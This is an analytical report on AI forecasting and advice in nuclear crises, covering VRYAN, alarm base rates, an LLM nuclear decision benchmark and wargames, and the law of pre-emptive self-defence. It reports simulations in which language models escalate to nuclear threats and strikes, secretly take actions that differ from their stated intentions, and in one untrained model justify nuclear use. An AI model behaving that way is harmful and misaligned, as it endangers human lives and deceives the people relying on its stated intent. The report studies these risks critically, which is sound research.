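The model produced a single number, which expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, though they would have preferred 70, and dangerously inferior at 40. The Politburo is said to have received monthly reports, and by 1984 the score was 45.

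If VRYAN's score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to a partly blacked-out passage, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. But the Board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo had made any contingency plans based on it. The Board could not tell how far VRYAN influenced the leaders' thinking, but suspected that they found it persuasive, since almost all of them had trained as engineers.

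Even on this account, the VRYAN model had serious faults. Its weights came largely from one war, fought mostly without nuclear weapons, and nobody could validate 40,000 weights against a single case. An error of about 11 per cent in the estimate of Soviet power would have moved the score from 45 to 40. The worst fault was the assumption that superiority leads to attack. VRYAN measured American capabilities, and its users treated the result as a forecast of American actions. Yet the United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union.

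Soviet officials also had some of their facts wrong. They believed the new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could fly 2,500 kilometres and reach Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. The actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow. It isn't known whether the wrong figure went into VRYAN, but no choice of weights would have corrected it.

### How close did 1983 come?

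VRYAN was also the name of a wider intelligence effort (historians usually call it RYaN) in which KGB officers abroad looked for signs of preparations for war. The effort is best known for its supposed part in the events of November 1983, when NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts the exercise's fictional script, in which fighting in Yemen drew in the superpowers and Soviet forces took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. In many popular accounts, Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for cover for a real attack and nearly struck first.

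Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, then a senior intelligence officer with the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. In a memo he wrote as he retired in 1989, he reported that the Soviet alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Two senior CIA officials accepted in their reply that the alert had been abnormally high.

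The State Department published both documents in 2021 but has since removed them from its official history without announcing it (National Security Archive, 2025). The Archive, a research group that campaigns for declassification, has put copies online with other evidence that the fear was genuine, including a Soviet military analysis from February 1984 that described NATO's exercises as having become hard to tell apart from real preparations for an attack.

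In December 1983 the CIA thought that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, according to another National Security Archive collection, and two American intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent conflict. The Board later called these estimates overconfident. It believed that the Soviet fear had been real and that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

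Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies to argue that RYaN was little more than a fledgling research project in 1983 and for years afterwards, so it could not have raised the alarm. He quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, telling the East German security chief in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Russian memoirs of the period don't mention Able Archer, and historians who use Eastern archives tend to find less danger than those who rely on Western ones. However, the KGB's archives remain closed, so his evidence about the KGB is mostly second-hand.

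The evidence for the air force alert is good, since even the CIA accepted it. There is much weaker evidence that the Politburo considered striking first or that a computer drove the crisis. The Board never saw the model's data and qualifies much of its description with "reportedly". If Miles is right, VRYAN may not have been producing anything leaders could act on in November 1983. The case is therefore more useful for showing how a government might build a bad threat forecast than as evidence that a forecast nearly caused a war.

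### What an alarm is worth

Even a much better system than VRYAN would struggle with rare events. Suppose a system monitors Allison and Herzog's ten technically advanced states, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret weapons programme in any year. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of real cases and has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so it wrongly flags each innocent state one year in twenty on average.

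That sounds like a good system. But for any one state, the chance that an alarm is right is

(0.005 × 0.90) / (0.005 × 0.90 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.083,

or about 8 per cent. Innocent states are so much more common than guilty ones that even a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms, all ten states | True alarms, all ten states | Chance that an alarm is right |
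|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | one every 2 years | one every 22 years | 8% |
| 1% | one every 10 years | one every 22 years | 31% |
| 0.1% | one every 100 years | one every 22 years | 82% |

At the 5 per cent rate, a government would see about ten false alarms before its first true one, and its officials might well have stopped paying attention by then.

A second source of evidence helps a lot if it is independent. If another system with the same error rates also flags the state, the chance that the alarm is right rises from 8 to 62 per cent, although both systems would flag only 81 per cent of real cases. If both use the same satellite images or the same defector's report, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second alarm adds little. If analysts already had good reason to think there was a 10 per cent chance that a state was starting a programme, a single alarm would raise it to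 67 per cent. But they would have to avoid counting the same evidence twice, as the reason for their suspicion and as an input to the system.

If a forecasting system raises no alarm, the chance that a given state has started a programme that year falls from one in 200 to about one in 1,900. Such a system could therefore do more to calm unfounded fears than to confirm real ones, if it does catch 90 per cent of cases.

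To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system catches at least 90 per cent of real cases, it would have to catch 29 in a row. At Allison and Herzog's rate of about one case every 20 years, that would mean about 580 years of waiting. The false-alarm rate is easier to test, but showing that it is below 1 per cent would still take about thirty years of watching all ten states without a false alarm.

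Developers can test a system on historical cases, but this works poorly for an LLM. For example, an LLM has probably read about Libya's nuclear programme and how it ended, so its forecast of Libya's behaviour in 2003 may be partly memory.

### How well AI forecasts now

The best way round this problem is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with a regular supply of new questions about politics, economics and other subjects, including the number of violent incidents in particular countries. It uses the Brier score, which is the average of

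(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and 0.101 for the best LLM (lower is better). It projected that LLMs would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. In a separate Metaculus contest that summer, an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth, ahead of most of the human entrants. These results are a year old and the models have improved since, so the best human forecasters may no longer be ahead.

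Other systems specialise in armed conflict. VIEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths from fighting in each country up to three years ahead. Recent violence is among the best predictors of more violence, which makes continuing wars much easier to forecast than new ones. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh (2022) call outbreaks in previously peaceful countries "the hard problem" of conflict prediction. Forecasting a first nuclear attack or a new weapons programme poses the same difficulty, with far fewer precedents.

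None of this tests forecasts of rare nuclear events, and a good Brier score would be little evidence of skill at forecasting them. In the example with ten states, a forecaster who always put the chance of a new programme at zero would miss every case but still score 0.005, far better than any superforecaster on ForecastBench. A forecaster who knew the true rate and always answered 0.5 per cent would score almost the same, 0.004975.

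Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe are hard to check, whether they come from people or AI systems. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, the median nuclear expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. If 2045 passes without such a disaster, that will only slightly favour the lower estimate, because both groups thought a disaster unlikely. Even if an AI system's forecast matched one group's, nobody would know whether it was right.

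### The person reading the forecast

People may believe an AI forecast too readily in a crisis. Armed forces have known for decades about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' crews had very little time to question the system.

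Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show how a general would behave. It does suggest that a short training course on AI might make officials trust it more than they should.

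Errors in a forecast are harder to catch when the system is opaque. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* compares the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov with an official relying on a deep-learning model. In September 1983 Petrov's warning system reported five American missiles at its highest level of confidence. He reported a malfunction because he knew how the satellites worked and that they could fail. The satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. If a deep-learning model gives a 94 per cent probability of a launch, the official can't reconstruct how it reached that figure and has much less basis for doubting it.

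If Petrov had passed on the warning, others would still have had to confirm it and decide what to do, so Nazir and Imtiaz overstate the risk when they say a Soviet strike would have been almost certain. But they are right to worry about opacity. Accuracy figures are also easy to misread. An Indian officer claimed 94 per cent accuracy for an AI targeting system used against Pakistan in 2025, but such a figure doesn't mean that 94 per cent of a system's alarms are right.

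Showing officials the reasons for a forecast would help, although SIPRI notes that people who fully understand a system may still have too little time to check it. Even the layout of a screen or the wording of a summary can make a leader more likely to escalate.

A government that knows which indicators its rival watches can also keep them normal while it prepares, or set them off as a bluff. If concealment halved the example system's detection rate to 45 per cent, only about 4 per cent of its alarms would be right. Attackers can also tamper with a machine-learning system's data. Governments sometimes mislead a rival unintentionally. The Board found that some of the material the United States passed to Moscow through double agents in the early 1980s could have suggested an American plan to strike first. American counter-intelligence may therefore have helped convince the KGB that its fear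 of an attack was justified.

### The case for using them anyway

All of these criticisms also apply to some extent to human analysts, whose record in 1983 was poor. Signs of Soviet fear began to appear in the early 1980s, but American agencies wrote no formal estimate on the subject until 1984. When they did, the Board says, they explained away facts that didn't fit. The FBI had noticed that Soviet spies were working harder to get American military plans, and double agents had revealed new instructions from Warsaw Pact intelligence services. None of this reached the analysts who needed it or was added to the official list of warning signs.

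Software that searches across agencies' files might have put these reports together, which seems a more realistic use of AI than predicting a leader's decisions. In *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022) think new technologies could either improve or degrade a government's ability to tell real alarms from false ones, and could give leaders more or less time to think. A warning that comes weeks earlier gives officials time to check it, but a faster answer during a missile alert may increase the pressure to act.

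Forecasts could also help correct leaders' misperceptions. Officials could rerun a model without its most alarming assumption and see whether the threat disappears. If the KGB had done this with VRYAN, it would have seen that it was only guessing that superiority leads to attack. But the KGB had no obvious wish to test that assumption, and a leader who is already convinced of a threat can order changes to a model until it predicts that threat.

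Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, thinks that prediction is the wrong goal. He runs LLMs through hundreds of simulated crises to map how one might escalate. He argues that refusing to use AI would itself be risky, because nuclear theory rests on a small number of historical crises. This is a fair argument for using simulations to find possibilities that planners have overlooked. But nuclear use in 30 per cent of simulated crises doesn't mean that the real chance is 30 per cent, because the runs reflect the model's training and instructions. Nazir and Imtiaz worry that planners who see an outcome often enough in simulations will start to expect it anyway.

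The Board's own remedy suits AI forecasts well. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation and give it two weights, one for how likely it was and one for how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. Let p be the chance that a threat is real, L the harm done by ignoring a real one, and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding makes sense when

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If ignoring a real programme would do twenty times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, an alarm is worth investigating whenever it has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being right. An alarm with an 8 per cent chance could therefore justify buying more satellite images or asking for an inspection. It would not come close to justifying an attack, because attacking over a false alarm would do far more harm than investigating one.

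## What do language models advise on nuclear decisions?

Even with a forecast of how likely a threat is, leaders must decide what to do about it, and some armed forces now use LLMs for that step too. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that the models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, though "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." Most nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will decide on any use of the weapons, but that promise doesn't cover the briefing papers that set out a leader's choices.

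A government considering whether to build nuclear weapons would read many policy papers before it had any weapons to control. If its analysts drafted those papers with an LLM, the model could affect how reasonable each option looked, including starting a weapons programme.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested what LLMs recommend in four kinds of nuclear decision. The team works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research centre, and at Scale AI, which has worked on military AI for the US government.

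Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios based on research about real crises. Each scenario leaves the acting state blank, so the researchers could present the same problem as Pakistan's, France's or China's. Filling in the blanks and adding some extra sentences produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models had to act as an adviser and pick one option. They answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, which gave about 380,000 responses. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 from American developers, and DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3 from Chinese ones. The benchmark has no answer key, so it measures what the models tend to choose, not whether their choices are right.

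| Decision | Scenarios | Choice measured | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Prompts on which all five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build nuclear weapons | 25 | Build them | 0% (Claude, ERNIE, Gemini) | 1% (GLM) | 99% |
| How to respond to another state's programme | 25 | High intervention | 1% (Claude) | 9% (DeepSeek) | 63% |
| Whether to accept arms control | 25 | Refuse | 41% (ERNIE) | 72% (GLM) | 65% |
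| How far to escalate in a crisis | 76 | Nuclear threat or use | 8% (ERNIE) | 23% (GLM) | 43% |

### Building a bomb, or stopping one

The models almost always advised against building nuclear weapons. In one scenario, Japan has several threatening neighbours, and powerful people in its armed forces and scientific community want a bomb. ERNIE advised against building one because of the NPT, the risk of an arms race in East Asia and the protection Japan gets from American nuclear weapons, which the scenario had not mentioned. The models recommended a bomb most often for Iran, in 5 per cent of responses overall and 17 per cent of Qwen's, but the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

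The design of the prompts weakens this near-unanimity as evidence. Every prompt about building a bomb included a sentence giving some officials' opinion, typically that the plan would violate the NPT, so there is no way to tell how that sentence affected the answers. The models also had only two options, to pursue a weapon or not. A model that favoured hedging by keeping Japan's options open would probably have had to choose "non-proliferation".

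Advice against a bomb may also be correct for most of the 43 states in this part of the test, which include New Zealand and Switzerland. A much more informative test of whether LLMs could encourage proliferation would cover only the few badly threatened states that Debs and Monteiro's theory singles out, and would vary how reliable their allies are.

When asked how to stop another state's nuclear programme, every model chose the middle option most often. That option can still be aggressive. In the published example, an unstable regime has bought weapon material on the black market, and the middle option is covert sabotage, between no action and a military operation. Claude chose no intervention in 48 per cent of responses, more than any other model. The rate of high intervention also varied with the acting state. Across all models, it was 22 per cent for Israel, 9 per cent for the United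 States and 2 per cent for Japan. The models may have learned the higher rate for Israel from accounts of its past raids.

The published example also mistakenly labels the military operation "no intervention" and taking no action "high intervention". This may be a misprint in the appendix. If the same error affected the scoring, it could move a model's rate, which never exceeds 9 per cent, by up to four percentage points, because each of the 25 scenarios counts equally.

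Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" added as an option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and each time they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. Some of the refusals in the main test may therefore have come from models that would have negotiated if given that option.

### Advice in a crisis

The crisis scenarios offer five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using them. In one scenario, conventional strikes by China have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. Gemini advised threatening to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued.

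Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses, and Claude never chose it. But Gemini also chose no escalation more often than any other model, at 58 per cent, so it would be misleading to call a model hawkish or cautious based on one average. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem more normal.

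The answers were also unstable. For 24 per cent of crisis prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear one in another. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent of prompts, and those prompts produced 78 per cent of its nuclear answers. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. The models ran at a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. Reducing that randomness would make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better.

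Changing the acting state had the largest effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and just under 10 per cent for the United States. GLM did so in 55 per cent of its responses for North Korea. These differences may partly reflect real policy, because Pakistan threatens early nuclear use against a conventional attack, and some responses for China cited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They may also reflect how the models' training data portrays North Korea. The benchmark can't separate these explanations.

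North Korea is unlikely to ask an American model for advice, but an American planner might well use one to simulate North Korea. If the model showed the same tendency in that role, the simulated North Korea would be about three times as ready to make nuclear threats as the United States would be in the same position.

Wording also had an effect, though a smaller one. The researchers added a sentence saying that the threat endangered the state's survival, followed by one saying that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. The two sentences together raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8 points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the survival sentence never appeared alone, it isn't clear which sentence caused the increase. Either could easily appear in a real prompt, since an official who already fears an attack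 will probably describe the situation that way.

### What happens in simulated wars

The results are much more alarming in games where LLMs make a series of decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

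At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, and 76 per cent of games reached threats of strategic attack. No model chose any of the eight actions involving a concession, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 per cent of actions. Nuclear threats rarely worked, as opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

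The 95 per cent figure covers every game that reached limited nuclear use or any higher step, and two of the higher steps are threats, not strikes. The game also included random accidents that replaced a model's action with a more extreme one. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* examines this rule. Accidents caused two of the three full nuclear wars, and Gemini started the third deliberately.

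The rules also reward escalation. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game. Strategic threats count for less until one side crosses the nuclear threshold. Both sides lose forces, but the rules Payne describes don't count civilian deaths. Some briefings come close to ordering an attack. One includes the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." A player that made a concession while its opponent kept escalating would lose territory, so it isn't very surprising that no model made one.

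Payne's finding that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a deadline is better supported. The model crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline and won three quarters of those with one. The deadline games used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause. Still, a model that seems restrained in one test may behave very differently in another, so a government that buys one for its planning staff can't rely on a single test.

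War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives more direct evidence that the rules matter. Its writers ran their own simulated dispute and were surprised that the models kept finding ways to avoid escalation. Giving one side, Red, tactical nuclear weapons didn't change this. The models used nuclear weapons only after the writers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

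### Why games and single questions disagree

GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 crisis responses in the benchmark, but it reached the tactical threshold or higher in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's tournament.

Part of such a gap is simple arithmetic. A game contains many decisions, and one nuclear strike is enough to count. If u is the chance of nuclear use in a single decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one use in n decisions is

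1 − (1 − u)^n.

A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, roughly Gemini's rate in the benchmark, would use one at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. At its own benchmark rate, GPT-5.2 would do so in only about one such game in 500, so repetition explains almost none of the change in its behaviour.

The rest must come from other differences between the tests. In a game the decisions aren't independent, because one side's escalation changes what the other faces on the next turn. A player can also escalate gradually, and a tactical strike on a military target may look like a small step after several turns of threats. In the benchmark, the nuclear option can be as drastic as a first strike with no build-up. The benchmark also doesn't give the model a score to compete for.

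A real crisis unfolds over time, as a game does, but leaders can delay, consult allies or negotiate privately, and few would consider captured territory a victory if they lost several cities to get it. Games are more useful for studying how escalation builds, and single questions for isolating the effect of a word or a country's name.

How often a model appears to choose nuclear action depends on whether the rate is measured per action or per game. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models from 2023 in an earlier set of games. In each game, copies of one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. In games that began without a conflict, only 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear,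 but this was an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game.

The nations also kept building up their armed forces, even though disarmament was available and brought benefits. In one game, GPT-3.5 played both a nation called Red and its rival Purple. As Red, it justified a full nuclear attack by pointing out that Purple had acquired nuclear weapons. This behavior differs sharply from the benchmark's near-unanimous advice against a bomb, although the models in the games were older and had different instructions.

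### Whether the restraint would last

Developers train LLMs to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and this training may account for much of their restraint. Rivera and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 without this training. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear, compared with none for the ordinary GPT-4. Its written justification for one attack was that many countries had nuclear weapons, followed by "We have it! Let's use it."

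The comparison is imperfect because the untrained version was also bad at following instructions, and some of its attacks may have been close to random. But it suggests that restraint depends partly on the developer's choices, which somebody else could reverse. Five of the eight models in the benchmark are open-weight. A government could privately retrain one on its own doctrine and intelligence reports, and the published results would then be a poor guide to the retrained model's advice. Even a model that always advised against building a bomb might not restrain officials who wanted one, since they could dismiss its answer as a foreign company's policy.

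The language a model uses may also affect its advice. The benchmark's prompts were all in English. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. A Japanese or Korean official might therefore get different advice from the same model.

Developers have also replaced many of the tested models since, so the percentages may already be out of date. A longer-lasting problem is that Jensen and colleagues didn't put their scenarios to human experts, so nobody knows whether a nuclear-option rate of 15 per cent is high. They cite an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which LLMs could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but its scenario, a war between the United States and China, had no nuclear options. Human players also escalated to a simulated nuclear exchange in Proud Prophet,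 an American wargame held in 1983, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025).

### Should planners use them?

Peters (2026) argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that the US military should use LLMs to explore how an enemy might react. Planners would give a model information about Chinese leaders, forces and objectives, then ask how China might react to a possible American strike. In his invented example, after a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base, the model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional retaliation, 20 per cent of no response, 10 per cent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 per cent of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several, and humans would still make the decision. Peters writes that refusing to use AI would be irresponsible if it predicts an enemy's reactions better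 than people do.

That condition is doubtful, because nobody has a record of similar crises against which to check the 10 per cent or the 2 per cent. In the benchmark, adding two sentences changed one model's rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points, the same as the gap between Peters's figures for Guam and Hawaii. Such changes might affect predictions less than recommendations, since the tasks are different, but planners would need to measure the effect before relying on numbers that precise.

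In the simulations Leo Keay describes in his essay for RUSI, a side usually turned to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a regional war, not when the state itself was collapsing. The strikes were mostly limited, and the fighting usually ended in a stalemate or bargaining. He found the same threshold in tabletop exercises with people. This agreement is weaker confirmation than independent methods would provide, because he had built lessons from human exercises and wargames into the simulations.

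Keeping people in wargames also has value because planners who only read summaries of LLM games miss the experience of playing. The European Leadership Network says the Proud Prophet wargame shocked its participants and helped move American policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Rivera and colleagues cite research by Emery, who found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use and suggested that human players learn empathy by feeling the weight of a decision.

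The most defensible use of the models is to find routes to escalation that planners have missed, as Keay suggests. This is narrower than the use Peters proposes. Planners could then apply the benchmark's methods to see which results stay the same when they run each scenario several times, swap the countries' names and remove the alarming sentences.

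## Could AI be used to justify striking first?

A government that wants to attack first has to persuade others, such as its own officials, its allies and the members of the UN Security Council. An AI system's forecast of the threat could help, because a number from a computer may seem more neutral than a minister's opinion.

The argument that this is dangerous has four steps. First, a forecast shows a growing risk that a rival will attack or build a bomb. Officials then describe the threat as imminent. That makes waiting look riskier than acting, because the next warning might come too late. Finally, the government attacks or readies its forces to attack at short notice.

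Reuters reported in 2018 that the Pentagon was funding secret research on AI that could anticipate a nuclear missile launch and track mobile launchers, including in North Korea. The public doesn't know how well the AI worked.

Such forecasts will produce many false alarms because the events are so rare, and outsiders can also manipulate the forecasts. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes how a country could trick two others into fighting. It could route a cyberattack on one through the other's computers, then add fake messages and recordings so that the victim's software attributes the attack to the wrong state. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, a fake AI-generated recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media during the fighting with India in May 2025. There is no public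 sign that either government acted on it.

### What "imminent" means in law

The UN Charter bans states from using force against each other, but Article 51 preserves their right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, a state must wait until the attack has begun.

Many governments and lawyers accept an earlier response if the attack is imminent. The classic test comes from the *Caroline* affair, a dispute over a British raid on an American steamer. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1842 that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Some lawyers would go further and let a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", its last chance to defend itself, even if the attack is still some way off. They apply this test mostly to cyberattacks and weapons of mass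 destruction.

Preventive attacks have much less legal support. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the United States voted with the rest of the Security Council to condemn the raid. The United States argued that a country's military capacity to harm another was not enough to justify force, and that nobody had shown that Iraq was planning an attack.

Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. A state may use force only when it has no peaceful way left to deal with the threat, and only as much force as it needs to end that threat.

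### Can a probability make a threat imminent?

Deeks and her colleagues think machine learning could help a state estimate how likely an enemy's preparations are to lead to an attack, and compare the harm from waiting too long with the harm from attacking unnecessarily. Health officials routinely weigh false positives against false negatives, but Deeks and her colleagues doubt that leaders do the same before going to war. A government that made the comparison honestly might attack less often.

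But a probability means little without a date. Suppose a forecast gives a 90 per cent chance that a rival will attack within ten years. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of an attack on any particular day is

1 − 0.1^(1/3650) ≈ 0.0006,

or about one in 1,600. The headline figure sounds like near-certainty, yet it gives no reason to think an attack is coming this week. Anyone who hears "90 per cent" without the time span could easily mistake a long-term danger for an imminent one.

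A short-term forecast is more relevant, but the law sets no percentage at which a threat becomes imminent. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by how immediate the threat is, how probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. The American and British governments later drew on his list. Bethlehem was writing about terrorist groups, but if his last two factors were applied to nuclear weapons, a government could argue that even a small probability of attack is enough, because the harm would be enormous and this might be the last chance to prevent it.

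The forecast also has to be good evidence, and Deeks and colleagues doubt that a forecast of a conventional attack would be. Machine learning finds correlations, but states often move troops without intending to fight, as Iraq did near the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s. There have been few recognised armed attacks since 1945, and their circumstances vary so much that one may be a poor guide to another. Governments would also choose different historical examples to train their software on. A government that interprets self-defence broadly might build that view into its model and then cite the model as independent support.

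A state that strikes first and claims self-defence must report the strike to the Security Council under Article 51 of the UN Charter. If it relied on a model whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct, it might be unable to explain why it believed an attack was coming.

A probability can support a claim that an attack is imminent, but to establish that claim, the state would still need evidence of what the enemy was preparing, when it would act and why only force would stop it.

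### Iraq in 2003

Even without AI, a government can use weak intelligence to justify a war, as the US did before it led the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and, unless stopped, would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and Energy Department specialists doubted that aluminium tubes central to the case were for centrifuges. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later, and investigators afterwards found that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

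President George W. Bush argued for changing the test of what counts as an imminent threat, so he did not need to show that an attack was close. His 2002 National Security Strategy called for adapting the idea of an imminent threat to modern enemies, and in January 2003 he rejected the view that America should wait until the threat was imminent. The formal legal case for invading Iraq relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions. The intelligence mattered most for winning political support.

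It is unclear whether an AI system would have produced a better estimate. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the daily intelligence briefs had made a few sources look like many, partly through repetition. An LLM that summarised the same briefs could have made the same mistake. If asked to trace each report back to its source, it could also have shown how few sources there were.

A probability estimate might not have restrained the leaders either. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reports that Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the government to treat a 1 per cent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as a certainty when deciding how to respond. A leader who applies that rule can use almost any forecast to justify acting.

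### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the US Mission to the United Nations justified the US strikes as collective self-defence of Israel. It said they aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop it "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon", and argued that it would be catastrophically dangerous to assume that Iran would never use a bomb. It did not claim that Iran, which had no bomb, was about to launch a nuclear attack.

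This was essentially a preventive argument, based on a prediction of Iran's behaviour that did not come from a consensus of American intelligence. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. Trump said in June that he didn't care what she said and that Iran was very close to having one.

The second campaign was much larger. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear infrastructure. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 in a month, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

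This time officials did claim that the threat was imminent, but their accounts conflicted. On the day of the attack, senior officials told reporters there were "indicators" that Iran could launch a pre-emptive attack, according to an Associated Press story in the Vernon Reporter. The next day, officials told congressional staff that no intelligence suggested Iran planned to attack American forces first, according to a Reuters story in the Bangor Daily News (2026) that cited two people familiar with the briefings. Trump said his objective was "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime", as quoted in Fox News' *Gabbard defers to Trump on 'imminent threat' as senators press intel stance*.

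The nuclear claim had a similar problem. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) accuses Iran of expanding its missile production to shield "efforts to reconstitute its nuclear program". Eight days later, Gabbard told the Senate in written testimony that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment, according to ABC News. ABC11's *Gabbard questioned on whether Iran posed 'imminent nuclear threat'* reports that Joe Kent, the administration's top counterterrorism official, had resigned the day before, arguing that Iran posed no imminent threat.

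Senators asked Gabbard whether the intelligence agencies had judged the nuclear threat imminent. She replied that only the president could determine that. Jacobson (2026) examines her answer in *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats. Is that true?* If a president can make that decision without the agencies' support, he can use forecasts that agree with him and easily ignore the rest.

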